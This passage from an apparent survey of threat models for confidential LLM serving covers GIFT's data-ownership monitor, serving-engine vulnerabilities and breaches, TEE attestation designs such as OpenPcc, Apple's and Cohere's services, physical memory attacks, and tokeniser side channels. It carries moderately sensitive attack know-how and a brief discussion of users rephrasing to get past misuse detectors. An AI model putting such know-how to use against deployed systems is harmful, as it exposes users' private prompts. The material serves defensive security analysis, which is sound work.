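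1. It rejects any kernel that nobody registered in advance.
2. It decrypts new inputs with the key of the user whom the engine names. A false name produces a failed decryption and no leak.
3. It applies a rule for that kernel, which says how ownership passes from inputs to outputs. If the data of two users would flow into the same output, it refuses to launch the kernel.
4. Before any result returns to the engine, it encrypts the result with the owner's key.

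In the example attack, the computation for Bob's reply would combine Bob's data with Alice's KV blocks, so the monitor would stop at the third step. The monitor also forbids reading any memory without a recorded owner, which protects data left by earlier requests.

Tracking every number through every GPU instruction would be far too slow, and GIFT avoids this with two observations. A user's data usually occupies whole rows or blocks of memory, and kernels rarely branch, so a developer can work out in advance where each one moves its data. Take a kernel that adds a fixed vector from the model to each row of a matrix with *B* rows, one per user, and *H* columns. Tracking at the level of instructions takes 7 × *B* × *H* operations. The GIFT rule takes

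2*B* + 1,

since it checks once that the vector belongs to the model, then reads the owner of each input row and copies it to the matching output row. With 32 users and 4,096 columns, that is 65 operations instead of 917,504. The monitor can therefore do its checking on the main processor while the GPU is busy with earlier kernels. Shi and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for 29 families of kernels, and used a tool that explores a program's possible paths to confirm that the kernels moved data in no other way.

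Bad timing can also make ownership records wrong. If one kernel reads Alice's cache while another overwrites it with Bob's data, the result will be recorded as Alice's even though it contains Bob's text. The monitor prevents this by delaying each kernel until kernels in other streams have finished writing to the memory it will read.

GIFT reduced throughput by at most 4.1% on vLLM and 2.3% on DistServe, an engine that separates prefill from decode, and required changing fewer than 120 lines in each engine. A variant that places the monitor in a TEE, so that the operating system need not be trusted either, had an overhead of up to 10.7%. These figures probably understate the slowdown for a service that depends on prefix caching, which Shi and colleagues do not list among the features they switched on. GIFT requires every piece of private data to have a single owner, so two customers could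 not share a cached document. It also adds a random number to each token before encrypting it, which prevents the engine from recognising a repeated prefix. Yan and Zhang's tests suggest that losing shared caches could slow responses far more than the monitor does.

### What GIFT still trusts and excludes

The monitor has only 5,600 lines of code, but GIFT's trusted computing base also includes a Linux kernel of about a million lines, NVIDIA's 1.4-million-line GPU driver, its CUDA runtime (the software that runs GPU kernels) and the hypervisor that separates the virtual machines. GIFT excludes vLLM and its dependencies, which total 3.6 million lines. Shi and colleagues defend trusting the rest on the grounds that the monitor exposes only 32 functions and that CUDA has had no publicly recorded vulnerability in ten years. The vulnerability record offers limited reassurance, since few outsiders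 can inspect the CUDA runtime for flaws and Shi and colleagues could not even establish its size.

GIFT does not cover side channels, denial of service or the correctness of answers. One side channel is cache timing, which may let one tenant learn about another. Another is length, because the engine handles one ciphertext per token and a special one marking the end of the answer. A compromised engine could therefore count the tokens in the lawyer's contract and in the reply.

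An attacker can deny service without compromising the engine. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* targets vLLM in its default configuration, where all tenants share one pool of cache memory, requests enter in order of arrival, and no tenant has a quota. Strict quotas per tenant, fair queueing and hard limits on length each weaken the attack. A threat model that excludes denial of service should therefore name the limits the operator applies, so that readers can tell whether the exclusion is harmless.

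Shi and colleagues exclude correctness because they assume users can spot a significantly degraded answer, which seems optimistic for the lawyer. The engine normally splits and extends sequences of encrypted tokens, so a compromised engine could presumably drop the tokens of one clause. The remaining tokens would all still belong to the lawyer, so every ownership check would pass. The lawyer would receive a fluent list of weak clauses with one missing and have no reason to suspect it.

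The design also assumes that software on the main processor never needs to read or alter user data. Cache-aware routers already break this assumption because they compare the text of prompts. The detectors that Zhang and colleagues attach to the engine would have to move behind the monitor too, so an operator cannot install both defences unmodified.

### The record of serving software

Past vulnerabilities support the decision to distrust the engine. Programs on different machines exchange objects by converting them to bytes and back, and Python's usual tool for this, pickle, can run code hidden in the bytes it receives. In 2024, Lumelsky and colleagues at the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickled objects over unauthenticated network connections, so anyone who could reach the connection could take over the server. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM,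 SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server (Lumelsky, 2025, *ShadowMQ*).

The resemblance comes from reused code. SGLang's developers note at the top of the vulnerable file that they adapted it from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both. Running two different engines is therefore a less reliable defence, because the same flaw can affect both. Lumelsky also found thousands of exposed connections of this type on the public internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers.

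Meta, NVIDIA and Modular patched their software. As of November 2025, Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete, according to Lumelsky. Lumelsky lists the flaw in vLLM as fixed because a newer, unaffected engine had become the default. But GitHub's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), the project's own advisory, says that the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine, because a fix would have been invasive and the flaw affected only deployments that split a model across several machines. They advised users with such deployments to keep them on a secure network, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), the official record, repeats the advice.

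Both accounts are accurate, but the advisory matters more for a threat model. Its advice handles a software fault by assuming that the operator keeps attackers off the internal network. The default internet threat model does not make that assumption.

Attackers can act on a newly announced flaw within hours, as they did with LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving models that also accept images. When a customer sent a link to an image, the server fetched whatever address the link contained, including addresses that should be reachable only from inside the operator's network. GitHub's *LMDeploy has Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via Vision-Language Image Loading* (2026) announced the flaw on 21 April at 15:04 UTC and listed all versions before 0.12.3 as affected. The security company Sysdig had set up a decoy server running a vulnerable version, and its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the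 first attack on it came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the announcement. No exploit code was public at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check. In eight minutes, the attacker tried to obtain the server's cloud credentials, looked for internal databases, and probed an administrative function that can cut the link between prefill and decode.

The figure of 12.5 hours depends on when the count starts. LMDeploy's developers had posted a notice in their own code repository on 18 April, and counting from then gives about 84 hours. Sysdig counts from a later point because such notices are hard to find unless someone is watching that repository, though a determined attacker could be. The evidence also comes from a single decoy, so it cannot show how likely an attack on any given server was within that time, and Sysdig has a commercial interest because it sells products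 that detect such attacks. The case does show that an attacker can build a working attack from an advisory overnight, even for a relatively obscure engine.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63764*, an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a later LMDeploy flaw that left servers exposed even with the fix installed. The software checked the address a customer supplied but not any address that site redirected it to, so the server could again end up fetching internal pages. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026) dates the disclosure to 21 July, three months after the first flaw's.

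Many operators patch slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that the network company Lumen had tracked since April 2026. Most of the infected machines appeared to run outdated AI services such as LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to models. A fix for the likely entry point in LiteLLM had been available since April, but the campaign was still infecting new servers when Lumen published its findings.

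In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests that customers had sent in a confidential mode. That mode relied on isolated hardware, which NEAR AI said protects data from the operator and the host but not from flaws in the software running inside it. A design like GIFT would have left the attacker with only ciphertext for the requests in progress. It would not have protected the account details or the two customers' API keys that the attacker found in logs.

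### Patching time as an assumption

A threat model that trusts the serving engine depends on how quickly the operator fixes vulnerabilities in it, so the threat model should state that time in hours. For example, it could state that "the operator installs security fixes for every component that handles prompts within 12 hours of a public advisory, or takes the component offline." A reviewer could dispute that claim, whereas "the operator keeps its software up to date" is too vague to dispute.

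If one serious flaw becomes public each month, on a random day, an operator who patches on a fixed date every month leaves each flaw open for 15 days on average, so the service has a publicly known flaw about half the time. Patching within 24 hours cuts this to roughly 3%, and patching within 12 hours cuts it to under 2%. Even a 24-hour patch would have been too late to stop the LMDeploy attacker.

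The statement should also say when the patching period starts, since the two possible starting points for LMDeploy are three days apart. It needs a separate clause for flaws that nobody intends to fix, such as those in the old vLLM engine, because the claim then rests on network isolation alone. A patching promise does not cover flaws that attackers find before the developers do, which is a reason to limit what a compromised engine can read, as GIFT does.

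### An adversary for each boundary

People who run a model on their own computer are their own operators, so they don't have to decide whether to trust one. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (September 2026) uses this setting to examine the software alone. Its threat model assumes that the operating system, hardware and cryptography work correctly, and defines four boundaries in the serving software, each with its own adversary.

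| Boundary | Adversary | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a model file | Someone who supplies a malicious file | No crash and no malformed file accepted in more than 12 million test runs |
| Prompts in memory after the answer | Another program under the same user account | Text from 11 of 12 earlier sessions still recoverable |
| Prompts on disk | Another program under the same user account | LM Studio's default settings logged prompts in plaintext; Ollama left none in the files examined |
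| Separation between clients | A client with a valid API key | One client restored another's saved conversation in 200 of 200 trials |

Turning off LM Studio's logging of sensitive data kept prompts out of the files examined. Copies in memory were harder to remove, because the engine, llama.cpp, made many copies of each prompt while parsing and formatting the request, then released the memory without erasing it. Each prompt carried a random identifier, which let the experimenters trace every surviving copy to its source. When they modified the software to erase some of these copies, the recoverable text shrank from 10.8 to 3.35 megabytes, but 11 of 12 sessions remained exposed, the same number as before. The 69% reduction in volume, taken alone, would therefore make the defence look much better than it was. Erasing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6%, so the difficulty lies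 in finding all the copies.

Pairing a boundary with an adversary is informative only if that adversary could do what the experimenters did. The experimenters examined complete snapshots of the engine's memory on a machine running Ubuntu. By default, Ubuntu stops an ordinary program from reading the memory of another program it did not start, even under the same account. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the adversary in the model could have taken those snapshots. If it could not, the copies in the engine's memory are still a hazard, but only if an attacker has more privileges than the model grants.

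The paper reports 200 successes in 200 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.1% to 100%. The attack succeeded because llama.cpp checked that a client had a valid key but not that the saved conversation belonged to that client. The check is missing on every run, so the repeated trials confirm that the flaw is reproducible but add little about other versions or settings, as the paper acknowledges. The flaw also requires the server's owner to have turned on saved conversations. Similarly, 12 million test runs without a crash do not give the probability that a malicious file will fail, because an attacker chooses the file deliberately.

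The same experiment shows how much the result depends on where one measures. After restoring the other client's conversation, the experimenters asked the model to continue it and checked whether a secret from it appeared in the reply. The secret appeared in all 50 trials for both Gemma and Qwen, in 25 for Nemotron and in one for Phi-4. A test that looked only at Phi-4's replies would have suggested that the clients were almost perfectly separated, even though the other client's conversation had been restored.

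## Models that trust only attested hardware

A contract lets the lawyer sue an operator that misuses the draft, but it doesn't help the lawyer detect the misuse. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's cloud service for AI requests from its devices in 2024, describes how data can escape without bad intent. A proxy that decrypts traffic may log thousands of requests during troubleshooting, and an administrator backing up a failing server may copy prompts along with everything else. Nobody outside the company could detect either mistake.

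A threat model can be written so that users don't have to rely on the operator's promises. The adversary then owns the machine, controls its operating system and hypervisor, and employs the people who run it. Users instead trust the companies that make the processors and GPUs, and software that the hardware has measured. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and that the model owner, the customer and the service provider all regard one another as potential attackers. They adopt the goal of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, of making it economically or logically unviable to read the data through the platform. This falls short of an absolute guarantee, so a reviewer needs to know what an attack would cost.

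### Releasing keys and decrypting prompts

The weights reach the host encrypted, and the key must stay off the host until the TEE proves what it is running. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a key management service holds the key and releases it in four steps.

1. The program in the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key service through the untrusted host.
2. It sends attestation evidence that contains the hashes of its software and a temporary public key.
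3. The key service verifies the hardware's signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program.
4. It encrypts the weights' key to the temporary public key, so only this TEE can recover it.

Whoever can edit the key service's rules can bypass all four steps. An attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account can decrypt the weights directly after one small policy change. The owner can avoid this by running a key service on its own machine, but then has to build it well and secure a connection to it over an outside network. If the key service still approves a retired software version with a known flaw, an attacker can also start that version, exploit the flaw and obtain the key.

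These measures do not protect the prompts. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the provider decrypts the customer's request outside the TEE and passes the plaintext in, so a customer offered "confidential inference" should ask whose data it protects. In the end-to-end arrangement, the customer's software encrypts the prompt and only the TEE decrypts it.

*OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype, implements the end-to-end version with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The TEE is a whole virtual machine, which generates a key pair at startup and never releases the private key. Intel's attestation service checks evidence from both the processor and the GPU and returns a single signed token. The difficulty is to show that the public key belongs to the machine the token describes, since a hostile gateway could swap in its own. OpenPcc solves this by having the token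 include the value

SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key),

where the nonce is a fresh random number from the attestation service and ‖ means that one follows the other. The customer's software recomputes the hash from the key it received and refuses to continue if the two differ. (Weaker ways of tying attestation to a connection allow relay attacks.) It also checks the token's signature and compares the reported settings with a policy, which requires, for example, that debugging is off.

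The customer's software then derives a session key and sends the encrypted prompt through the gateway, which can determine only which machine should receive it. Software inside the TEE decrypts the prompt and re-encrypts it for the GPU, which blocks access from outside the virtual machine. Before sending the answer, the machine wipes the prompt, its keys and its KV-cache entries.

The prototype serves a model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU. Larger models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those connections out of scope. NVIDIA has a way to attest a group of its GPUs together with the switches between them, but *OpenPcc* leaves multi-GPU serving to future work. A security claim about a large model therefore needs separate evidence that the links between its GPUs are secure.

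### Checking the software behind the hash

A hash only identifies a program, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic give three ways to connect the program to source code that others have audited. Several parties can build it independently and compare results, which requires every build step to be exactly reproducible. Analysts can use specialised tools to compare the finished binary with the source. The parties can also adopt a program that a third party has already built and checked. These checks matter because the build machine is an attractive target, and malicious code added there ends up inside the TEE with a valid signature.

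Apple publishes the hashes of its production software in an append-only log, and its devices send data only to machines whose attested hashes appear there. Outsiders can inspect the software, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced public research tools and rewards for finding flaws. But Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, and until then a device can accept a version that no outsider has examined. The log deters malicious releases because it keeps permanent evidence of them, but it does not prevent them.

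*OpenPcc* criticises Apple because outsiders can inspect Apple's software but cannot rebuild all of it from source. The criticism is fair, but the OpenPcc prototype does not meet that standard either. A comparison table gives OpenPcc full marks on seven properties, including reproducible builds and user anonymity, but according to the paper's discussion of future work, the image is not yet reproducible and the relay needed for anonymity does not exist. The prototype's client also accepts processors whose security firmware is reported as out of date. The security analysis relies on hashes of the kernel and application, but the only processor-side software hash in the list of implemented checks is that of the virtual machine's firmware. These gaps don't undermine the design, but they would matter to a customer who relied on the prototype today.

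### What OpenPcc costs

The experiments compare OpenPcc with the same engine and gateway running without the hardware protections, across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. Time to first token rose by a median of 6.73%. The increase was below 10% in 11 combinations and reached 28.9% for 32-token prompts served one at a time, where there is little GPU work and a fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. Decoding speed fell by a median of 3.78%.

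Attestation itself is slow, at about 2 seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start. The gateway reduces the cost by reusing a token for up to five minutes. If *N* requests share a token, the average cost of attestation per request, in milliseconds, is

2,032/*N* + 1.53,

where 1.53 is the time the customer's software needs for its checks. At the measured speed of 88 tokens per second and 128 tokens per answer, one stream fits about 206 requests into five minutes, which gives roughly 11 milliseconds each. The average hides the customer who arrives just after a token expires and waits the full two seconds.

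The longest prompt in these tests was 1,024 tokens. As with GIFT, the figures probably understate the slowdown for a service that relies on prefix caching, which a machine cannot do if it wipes the KV cache after every request.

### What still has to be trusted

Excluding the operator leaves a long list of things that must behave correctly to keep the lawyer's contract secret:

- the processor, its firmware, and the keys its maker uses to vouch for it;
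- the GPU, with its own firmware and keys;
- the service that verifies the attestation evidence;
- the operating system, GPU driver and serving engine inside the TEE;
- the machines and tools that built this software;
- the lawyer's own computer, including the program that checks the evidence.

The serving engine is the weak point, as the intrusion at NEAR AI showed. The variant of GIFT that protects its monitor with a TEE keeps the engine outside the TEE, which removes it from the list. The last item is easy to overlook. If the lawyer uses an ordinary web page, the operator supplies the code that checks the operator's evidence and can change that code each time the page loads. An installed client whose code others have audited avoids this.

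### Two deployed services

Apple's original service runs on servers Apple designed, with its own chips. Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that the service would also run on Google's cloud (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the threat model carries over to hardware Apple does not own. Cohere sells businesses a service called Model Vault Encrypted, and its *Security Model* lists what the service trusts, what it defends against and what risk remains.

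| | Apple, own data centres | Apple, on Google Cloud | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the hardware | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA |
| Host operating system | Part of Apple's measured software | Trusted, but open to inspection | Untrusted |
| Attacker with physical access | Included | Included, with a public ledger of machines | "Deep" access listed as residual risk |
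| Side channels | Not discussed separately | Treated as a reason not to rely on TEEs alone | Listed as residual risk |
| Link between requests and people | Third-party relay and anonymous credentials | Same requirement | Dedicated machines for each customer; traffic patterns visible |

The services differ most in how they treat the host. Cohere treats the host's operating system and hypervisor as hostile, which keeps its trusted computing base small. Apple counts every component on Google's machines as trusted, from firmware to application code, and applies its inspection rules to all of them. Apple includes the host because it expects some attacks from it to get through, including side channels. Customers have to trust less under Cohere's model if the TEE works perfectly, but Apple's model has another layer of defence if the TEE leaks. Both approaches depend on someone inspecting the code.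 Google Cloud describes the host software as open source and jointly engineered with Apple, which should make inspection easier. Apple was still phasing in the protections on Google's machines over the summer of 2026.

The move also partly answers *OpenPcc*'s main complaint about the original service, which is that Apple both runs it and vouches for the hardware. For components that could leak user data, Apple now requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. A dishonest maker could no longer vouch for a false machine alone. (The same table in *OpenPcc* gives Google's own confidential service full marks for separating the two roles, although the accompanying text faults it for combining them.)

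Cohere lists itself among the parties that customers need not trust. This is true of Cohere's administrators, but Cohere also supplies the software inside the TEE. Customers can inspect this code and rebuild the virtual machine's image, so the claim holds for those who do this or trust someone else to do it. Cohere acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware makers and cloud platforms is closed source, so customers cannot inspect it.

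### Physical attacks

The most serious objection to trusting only attested hardware is that an adversary who owns the machine can open it, and server TEEs have repeatedly failed against people with hardware access. Many of these attacks exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, so someone watching the connection to the memory can recognise repeated values without decrypting anything. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this as a major root cause of two attacks disclosed in 2025. Both need an interposer, a device the attacker fits between a memory module and its slot.

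In TEE.fail, the attacker uses the interposer to record encrypted memory traffic and works out secrets from the patterns. In Battering RAM, the attacker uses it to make two addresses lead to the same physical memory and extracts secrets through the duplicate address. WireTap, also from 2025, used an interposer on older DDR4 memory to recover the key that an Intel server used to sign its attestations. BadRAM, from 2024, needed only brief access, to rewrite a small chip that reports the memory module's size. This created duplicate addresses that let attackers tamper with memory protected by AMD's TEE and fake its attestation. AMD responded with firmware that checks for such duplicates at startup, but Intel and AMD consider interposer attacks outside the guarantees of their memory encryption.

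On Intel's TEEs, the damage extends beyond the machine under attack because the attestation key sits in main memory. An attacker who extracts the key from a server at home can sign false evidence for any software. OpenPcc's threat model gives the cloud operator control of the physical hardware, but its analysis of forged tokens makes the conflicting assumption that the hardware's keys are out of reach. An operator with an extracted key could sign evidence that commits to a public key it chose, and would then presumably need only a genuine GPU report to complete the deception.

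Sakurai responds by checking where a machine is located as well as what it runs. Each processor has a unique Chip ID, which appears in the evidence or in the maker's certificates. An organisation such as a cloud provider signs a certificate for the Chip ID of every machine it guards. The customer's software performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the Chip ID matches one of these certificates. A forger with a stolen key fails this check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a server or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker.

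AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but each covers only its own chips, and AMD's is for cloud providers. Proof of Cloud, a shared registry, lists a machine only after a majority vote of its members and costly measures such as physical inspection. Sakurai's version is cheaper and works across manufacturers, but the customer has to trust the organisation that signs.

Trusting someone to vouch for a machine's location brings back some of the trust that the approach was meant to remove. TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If a small AI company rents servers from a large cloud provider, the check is valuable because the provider can vouch for the location and the company gains nothing by lying. If the operator owns the data centre, its endorsement is another promise from the operator, although a narrower one, because a user would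 be relying on locks, guards and procurement and not on the conduct of every administrator with a password. The organisation that signs may not control the building either. Apple relies on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC for physical security, according to an assurance report on the system that provisions its machines (Apple, 2026).

Apple's defence assumes that somebody will eventually compromise a machine, and tries to make doing so unrewarding. Apple photographs components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has a third party observe the checks on arrival. It also uses what it calls target diffusion, in which a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the sender, and the user's device encrypts each request so that only a few machines can read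 it. The load balancer chooses those machines without knowing whose request it is.

Suppose a system has 10,000 machines, 50 of them, chosen effectively at random, can read each request, and an attacker controls one machine. The attacker can decrypt 0.5% of requests but cannot choose whose. A person who sends 138 requests has roughly an even chance that the attacker can read at least one, since 0.995¹³⁸ ≈ 0.5. This is good protection for a person the attacker wants to target, but weaker protection for a population that sends millions of requests. Random selection would do little for Cohere's customers, because each has dedicated machines and an attacker knows which ones to target.

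### Tokenisation inside a TEE

A TEE encrypts the contents of memory, but the host can still learn which parts of memory a program uses. Tokenisers look up pieces of the prompt in tables, and *OTRO* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) explains how an attacker can reconstruct text from these lookups. The tables stay at the same addresses and don't change while the server runs, so the attacker first sends known prompts to learn which address holds which entry. The tokeniser splits each word into characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces according to fixed rules. For example, if the prompt contains "BPE" after a space, the tokeniser looks up the individual characters and then the possible pairs. If the next round of lookups includes pairs that contain the space and "B" as a single piece, the attacker knows that these two have merged. Following the lookups to the end reveals the tokens. TDXRay,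 an earlier attack on Intel's TEE, used this method to recover prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals, without decrypting any memory.

Lee and colleagues' defence, also called OTRO, uses oblivious RAM, a technique that makes the addresses a program visits independent of the data it looks up. The tokeniser's tables are stored in a secretly shuffled order. The program copies each entry it fetches into a small store, which it searches in full on every lookup. If the entry is already there, the program fetches a dummy from the shuffled table so that the access pattern looks the same. Once the dummies are used up and the store is full, the table needs reshuffling, which is slow. Since the tables never change, OTRO keeps several copies in different orders and reshuffles one while using another. It also tokenises the next part of a prompt while the GPU processes the previous part, which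 hides much of the remaining delay.

For prompts of 2,000 words, time to first token was still 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as without protection, although the total was only about 260 milliseconds. At 100,000 words, three of the four models tested were 2 to 4% faster than their unprotected versions. The defence used 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of extra memory. It worked poorly for Gemma-3-4B, which remained 1.4 to 1.9 times slower beyond 16,000 words because this small model's GPU processing finished too quickly to mask the time spent reshuffling. These comparisons probably make OTRO look slightly better than it is, because Lee and colleagues also disabled the tokeniser's usual cache in the baseline.

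OTRO does not hide the length of the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this leak with 20,000 real prompts, assuming that the attacker has the full list and tries to identify which one a user sent. Length alone narrowed the list to about 46 candidates on average (5.54 bits of uncertainty). The number of table lookups narrowed it to about three, but padding with dummy lookups removed nearly all of that extra information. For prompts over 500 bytes, the length left only about two candidates. An attacker who holds a set of draft contracts could therefore often tell which one the lawyer sent, but could not read a contract outside that set.

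GIFT has no server-side tokeniser to attack, which is a simpler solution when the customer installs software anyway. Most designs ignore the problem. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that every trusted-hardware scheme in a survey excluded the side channels it was most exposed to. This may have been reasonable when attacks on inference were hypothetical, but side channels have since been shown to expose prompts.

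### Monitoring for misuse

An operator that can't read prompts can't easily see that someone is using the model to write malware, or investigate a complaint afterwards. It also can't debug in the ordinary way. Apple's machines have no remote shell or general logging, and they can send out only metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance. Because the credentials are anonymous, Apple couldn't trace a request to an account even if it somehow knew the request was harmful. Apple accepts these limits in order to provide the guarantee. Cohere knows which business each machine serves, so it could end that customer's contract, but it would need evidence from somewhere other than the prompts.

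One answer is to move the monitoring inside the TEE. A detector like those of Zhang and colleagues could run as part of the measured software and block a prohibited answer without showing the prompt to anyone. Customers could inspect the detector and use attestation to check that the operator had not replaced it. But a blocked user could rephrase and try again, and the operator would not notice a campaign spread over many innocent-looking requests.

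The detector could also report each refusal to the operator. A yes-or-no flag reveals at most one bit per request, and a threat model can make this loss of privacy explicit by listing the flag in the leakage function. But an operator that could freely change the detector's rules might flag every prompt that mentions a particular company, and so learn whether the lawyer's contract mentions it. The rules therefore need to be part of the measured software and recorded in the same public log as the rest of the code. As a result, the operator responds more slowly to new kinds of misuse, and attackers can see what the detector looks for.

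## Where transport encryption ends and how long it must hold

Threat models often cover the network only with a statement that the service uses TLS, whether they trust the operator or only the hardware. A reader cannot check this statement because it doesn't specify which machine decrypts the prompt or how many years the encryption must resist someone who kept a copy of the encrypted traffic.

TLS also proves less about the server than customers may assume. A certificate ties a public key to a hostname. Ritz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* that it gives no assurance about the software behind that name, so a compromised server can still present a valid certificate. The browser cannot distinguish the intended server from any other machine that holds the hostname's private key.

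### Three places to end TLS

Suppose a content-delivery company runs the edge proxy for the lawyer's service, while the operator runs the gateway and the inference nodes (the machines with the GPUs). TLS can end at the proxy, the gateway or the inference nodes.

| TLS ends at | Who joins the trusted computing base | What the operator can still do with requests |
|---|---|---|
| Edge proxy | The content-delivery company and its administrators; the gateway, endpoint picker and inference nodes; every link between them that nobody re-encrypts | Filter attacks at the edge, check API keys, route by cache |
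| Gateway | The gateway, endpoint picker and inference nodes, with their administrators; the links behind the gateway | Check API keys, route by cache |
| Inference node | The node's engine, operating system, drivers and administrators; any machine to which it sends KV state | Spread load without looking at the request |

An operator can also decrypt at the edge, then use a second TLS connection to the gateway and a third to the node. This protects against anyone who taps the links, but the edge proxy remains in the trusted computing base because it holds the contract in plaintext in memory between connections. The operator could truthfully tell the lawyer that the data are encrypted on every link, even though the content-delivery company's administrators could read them.

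Ending TLS at the node removes most of these readers, at a price. The API key is inside the encrypted request, so the gateway can't check it, and the router loses cache matching, as it does when customers encrypt prompts to a TEE. Certificates become harder to manage too. If a thousand nodes share one hostname and one private key, an attacker who steals the key from any of them can impersonate the whole service. (The thief still can't read earlier traffic, since TLS 1.3 normally agrees on fresh keys for each connection.)

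### Behind the gateway

Behind the gateway, the contract or data derived from it still crosses links to the endpoint picker, the engine, any GPU workers on other machines and, where the operator separates prefill from decode, the decode machine. According to vLLM's security documentation, traffic between machines, including KV-cache transfers, is insecure by default, and operators should put the machines on an isolated network. By default, then, protection for traffic behind the engine's API depends on a firewall.

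The volume of data probably explains some of the reluctance to encrypt. Take a model with 80 layers that stores 8 keys and 8 values per layer for each token, each consisting of 128 two-byte numbers. One token then takes

80 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

and a contract of 10,000 tokens becomes about 3.3 gigabytes, which the decode machine needs before it can continue the answer. Engines often move this data by remote direct memory access, in which one machine's network card writes straight into another machine's memory. Ordinary TLS software doesn't cover such transfers, so an operator who wants to encrypt them has to do so lower down, for example with IPsec on the network cards.

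Someone who copied this stream and had the model's weights could load the state into their own engine and prompt the model to repeat the contract. Anyone can obtain the weights of an open-weight model. In the llama.cpp experiment, one client similarly restored another's conversation, and the model's output revealed the secret in it. A threat model should therefore list the link between prefill and decode alongside the public internet and state whether encryption or isolation protects that link. Relying on isolation means trusting whoever configures the network and every other program that can reach it.

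### Keeping intermediaries blind

Oblivious HTTP, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024 as RFC 9458, separates a customer's identity from the content of their requests. It places a relay, run by a different company, between the customer and the service.

1. The lawyer's software encrypts the request to the public key of the service's oblivious gateway.
2. It sends the ciphertext to the relay over TLS.
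3. The relay forwards the ciphertext over its own connection, without the lawyer's internet address.
4. The gateway decrypts the request and encrypts the answer so that only the lawyer's software can read it. The relay carries the answer back.

The relay can identify who sent a request and when, but can't read it. The gateway can read the contract but receives only the relay's address. This separation depends on a non-collusion assumption, that the relay and the gateway never combine their records. If they did, matching the times would link many requests to their senders. This could happen without the companies conspiring, if a court ordered both to hand over their logs or one intruder broke into both. A useful threat model includes the names of the two companies and whether they share an owner or a hosting provider. An observer who watches both sides of the relay may also be able to match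 packets by size and timing.

Oblivious HTTP hides little in the lawyer's case, because the contract names the parties and an API key would identify the firm. Apple pairs its relay with anonymous credentials for this reason. A dishonest gateway could also give each customer a different public key to identify them, so customers need a way to check that they all receive the same one. If the decryption key exists only inside a TEE, the operator's proxies, like the relay, cannot read the requests.

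Some intermediaries are harder to replace, such as the proxies that many companies use to decrypt and inspect their employees' traffic. Such a proxy makes separate connections to the customer and the server, each with its own handshake. Attested TLS ties the evidence to a handshake, so the server's evidence refers to a connection that the customer's software has no part in. *Bridging Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocol Proxies* (Ritz, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lets the proxy help set up the connection and then excludes the proxy from it.

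1. The client obtains the server's public key in a signed document and checks the signature.
2. In its first TLS message, the client includes a fresh public key of its own and a random number encrypted to the server's key. The proxy forwards both.
3. The server decrypts the number, which proves that it holds the private key, and returns a second random number encrypted to the client's fresh key.
4. Both ends derive a shared secret from the two numbers. The server puts a hash that depends on the secret into its evidence, which it encrypts so that the proxy can't read it.
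5. As soon as the handshake finishes, the client starts a key update that mixes in the secret. The proxy can't compute the new keys, and from then on it only forwards ciphertext.

The proxy can read and rewrite whatever passes through it until the key update, so the client must hold back the prompt until then. The proxy also has to cooperate by forwarding the new messages and switching to plain forwarding at the right moment. A proxy that refuses could presumably block the lawyer's connection, but it could not read the contract if the client waits for the update before sending it. Operators may dislike this because a proxy that sees only ciphertext can't filter attacks. The proposal is an individual draft from July 2026 that expires in January 2027, so a threat model shouldn't treat it as an established standard.

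### What has to stay hard to break

A TLS connection relies on a key exchange, the server's signature and a symmetric cipher such as AES, and they don't all have to stay secure for equally long. The signature only has to resist forgery during the handshake, because someone who learns to forge it in 2030 can't interfere with a connection that ended in 2026. The key exchange and the cipher have to hold for as long as the data must stay secret. The cipher is the smaller worry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, but it doesn't affect systems in use.

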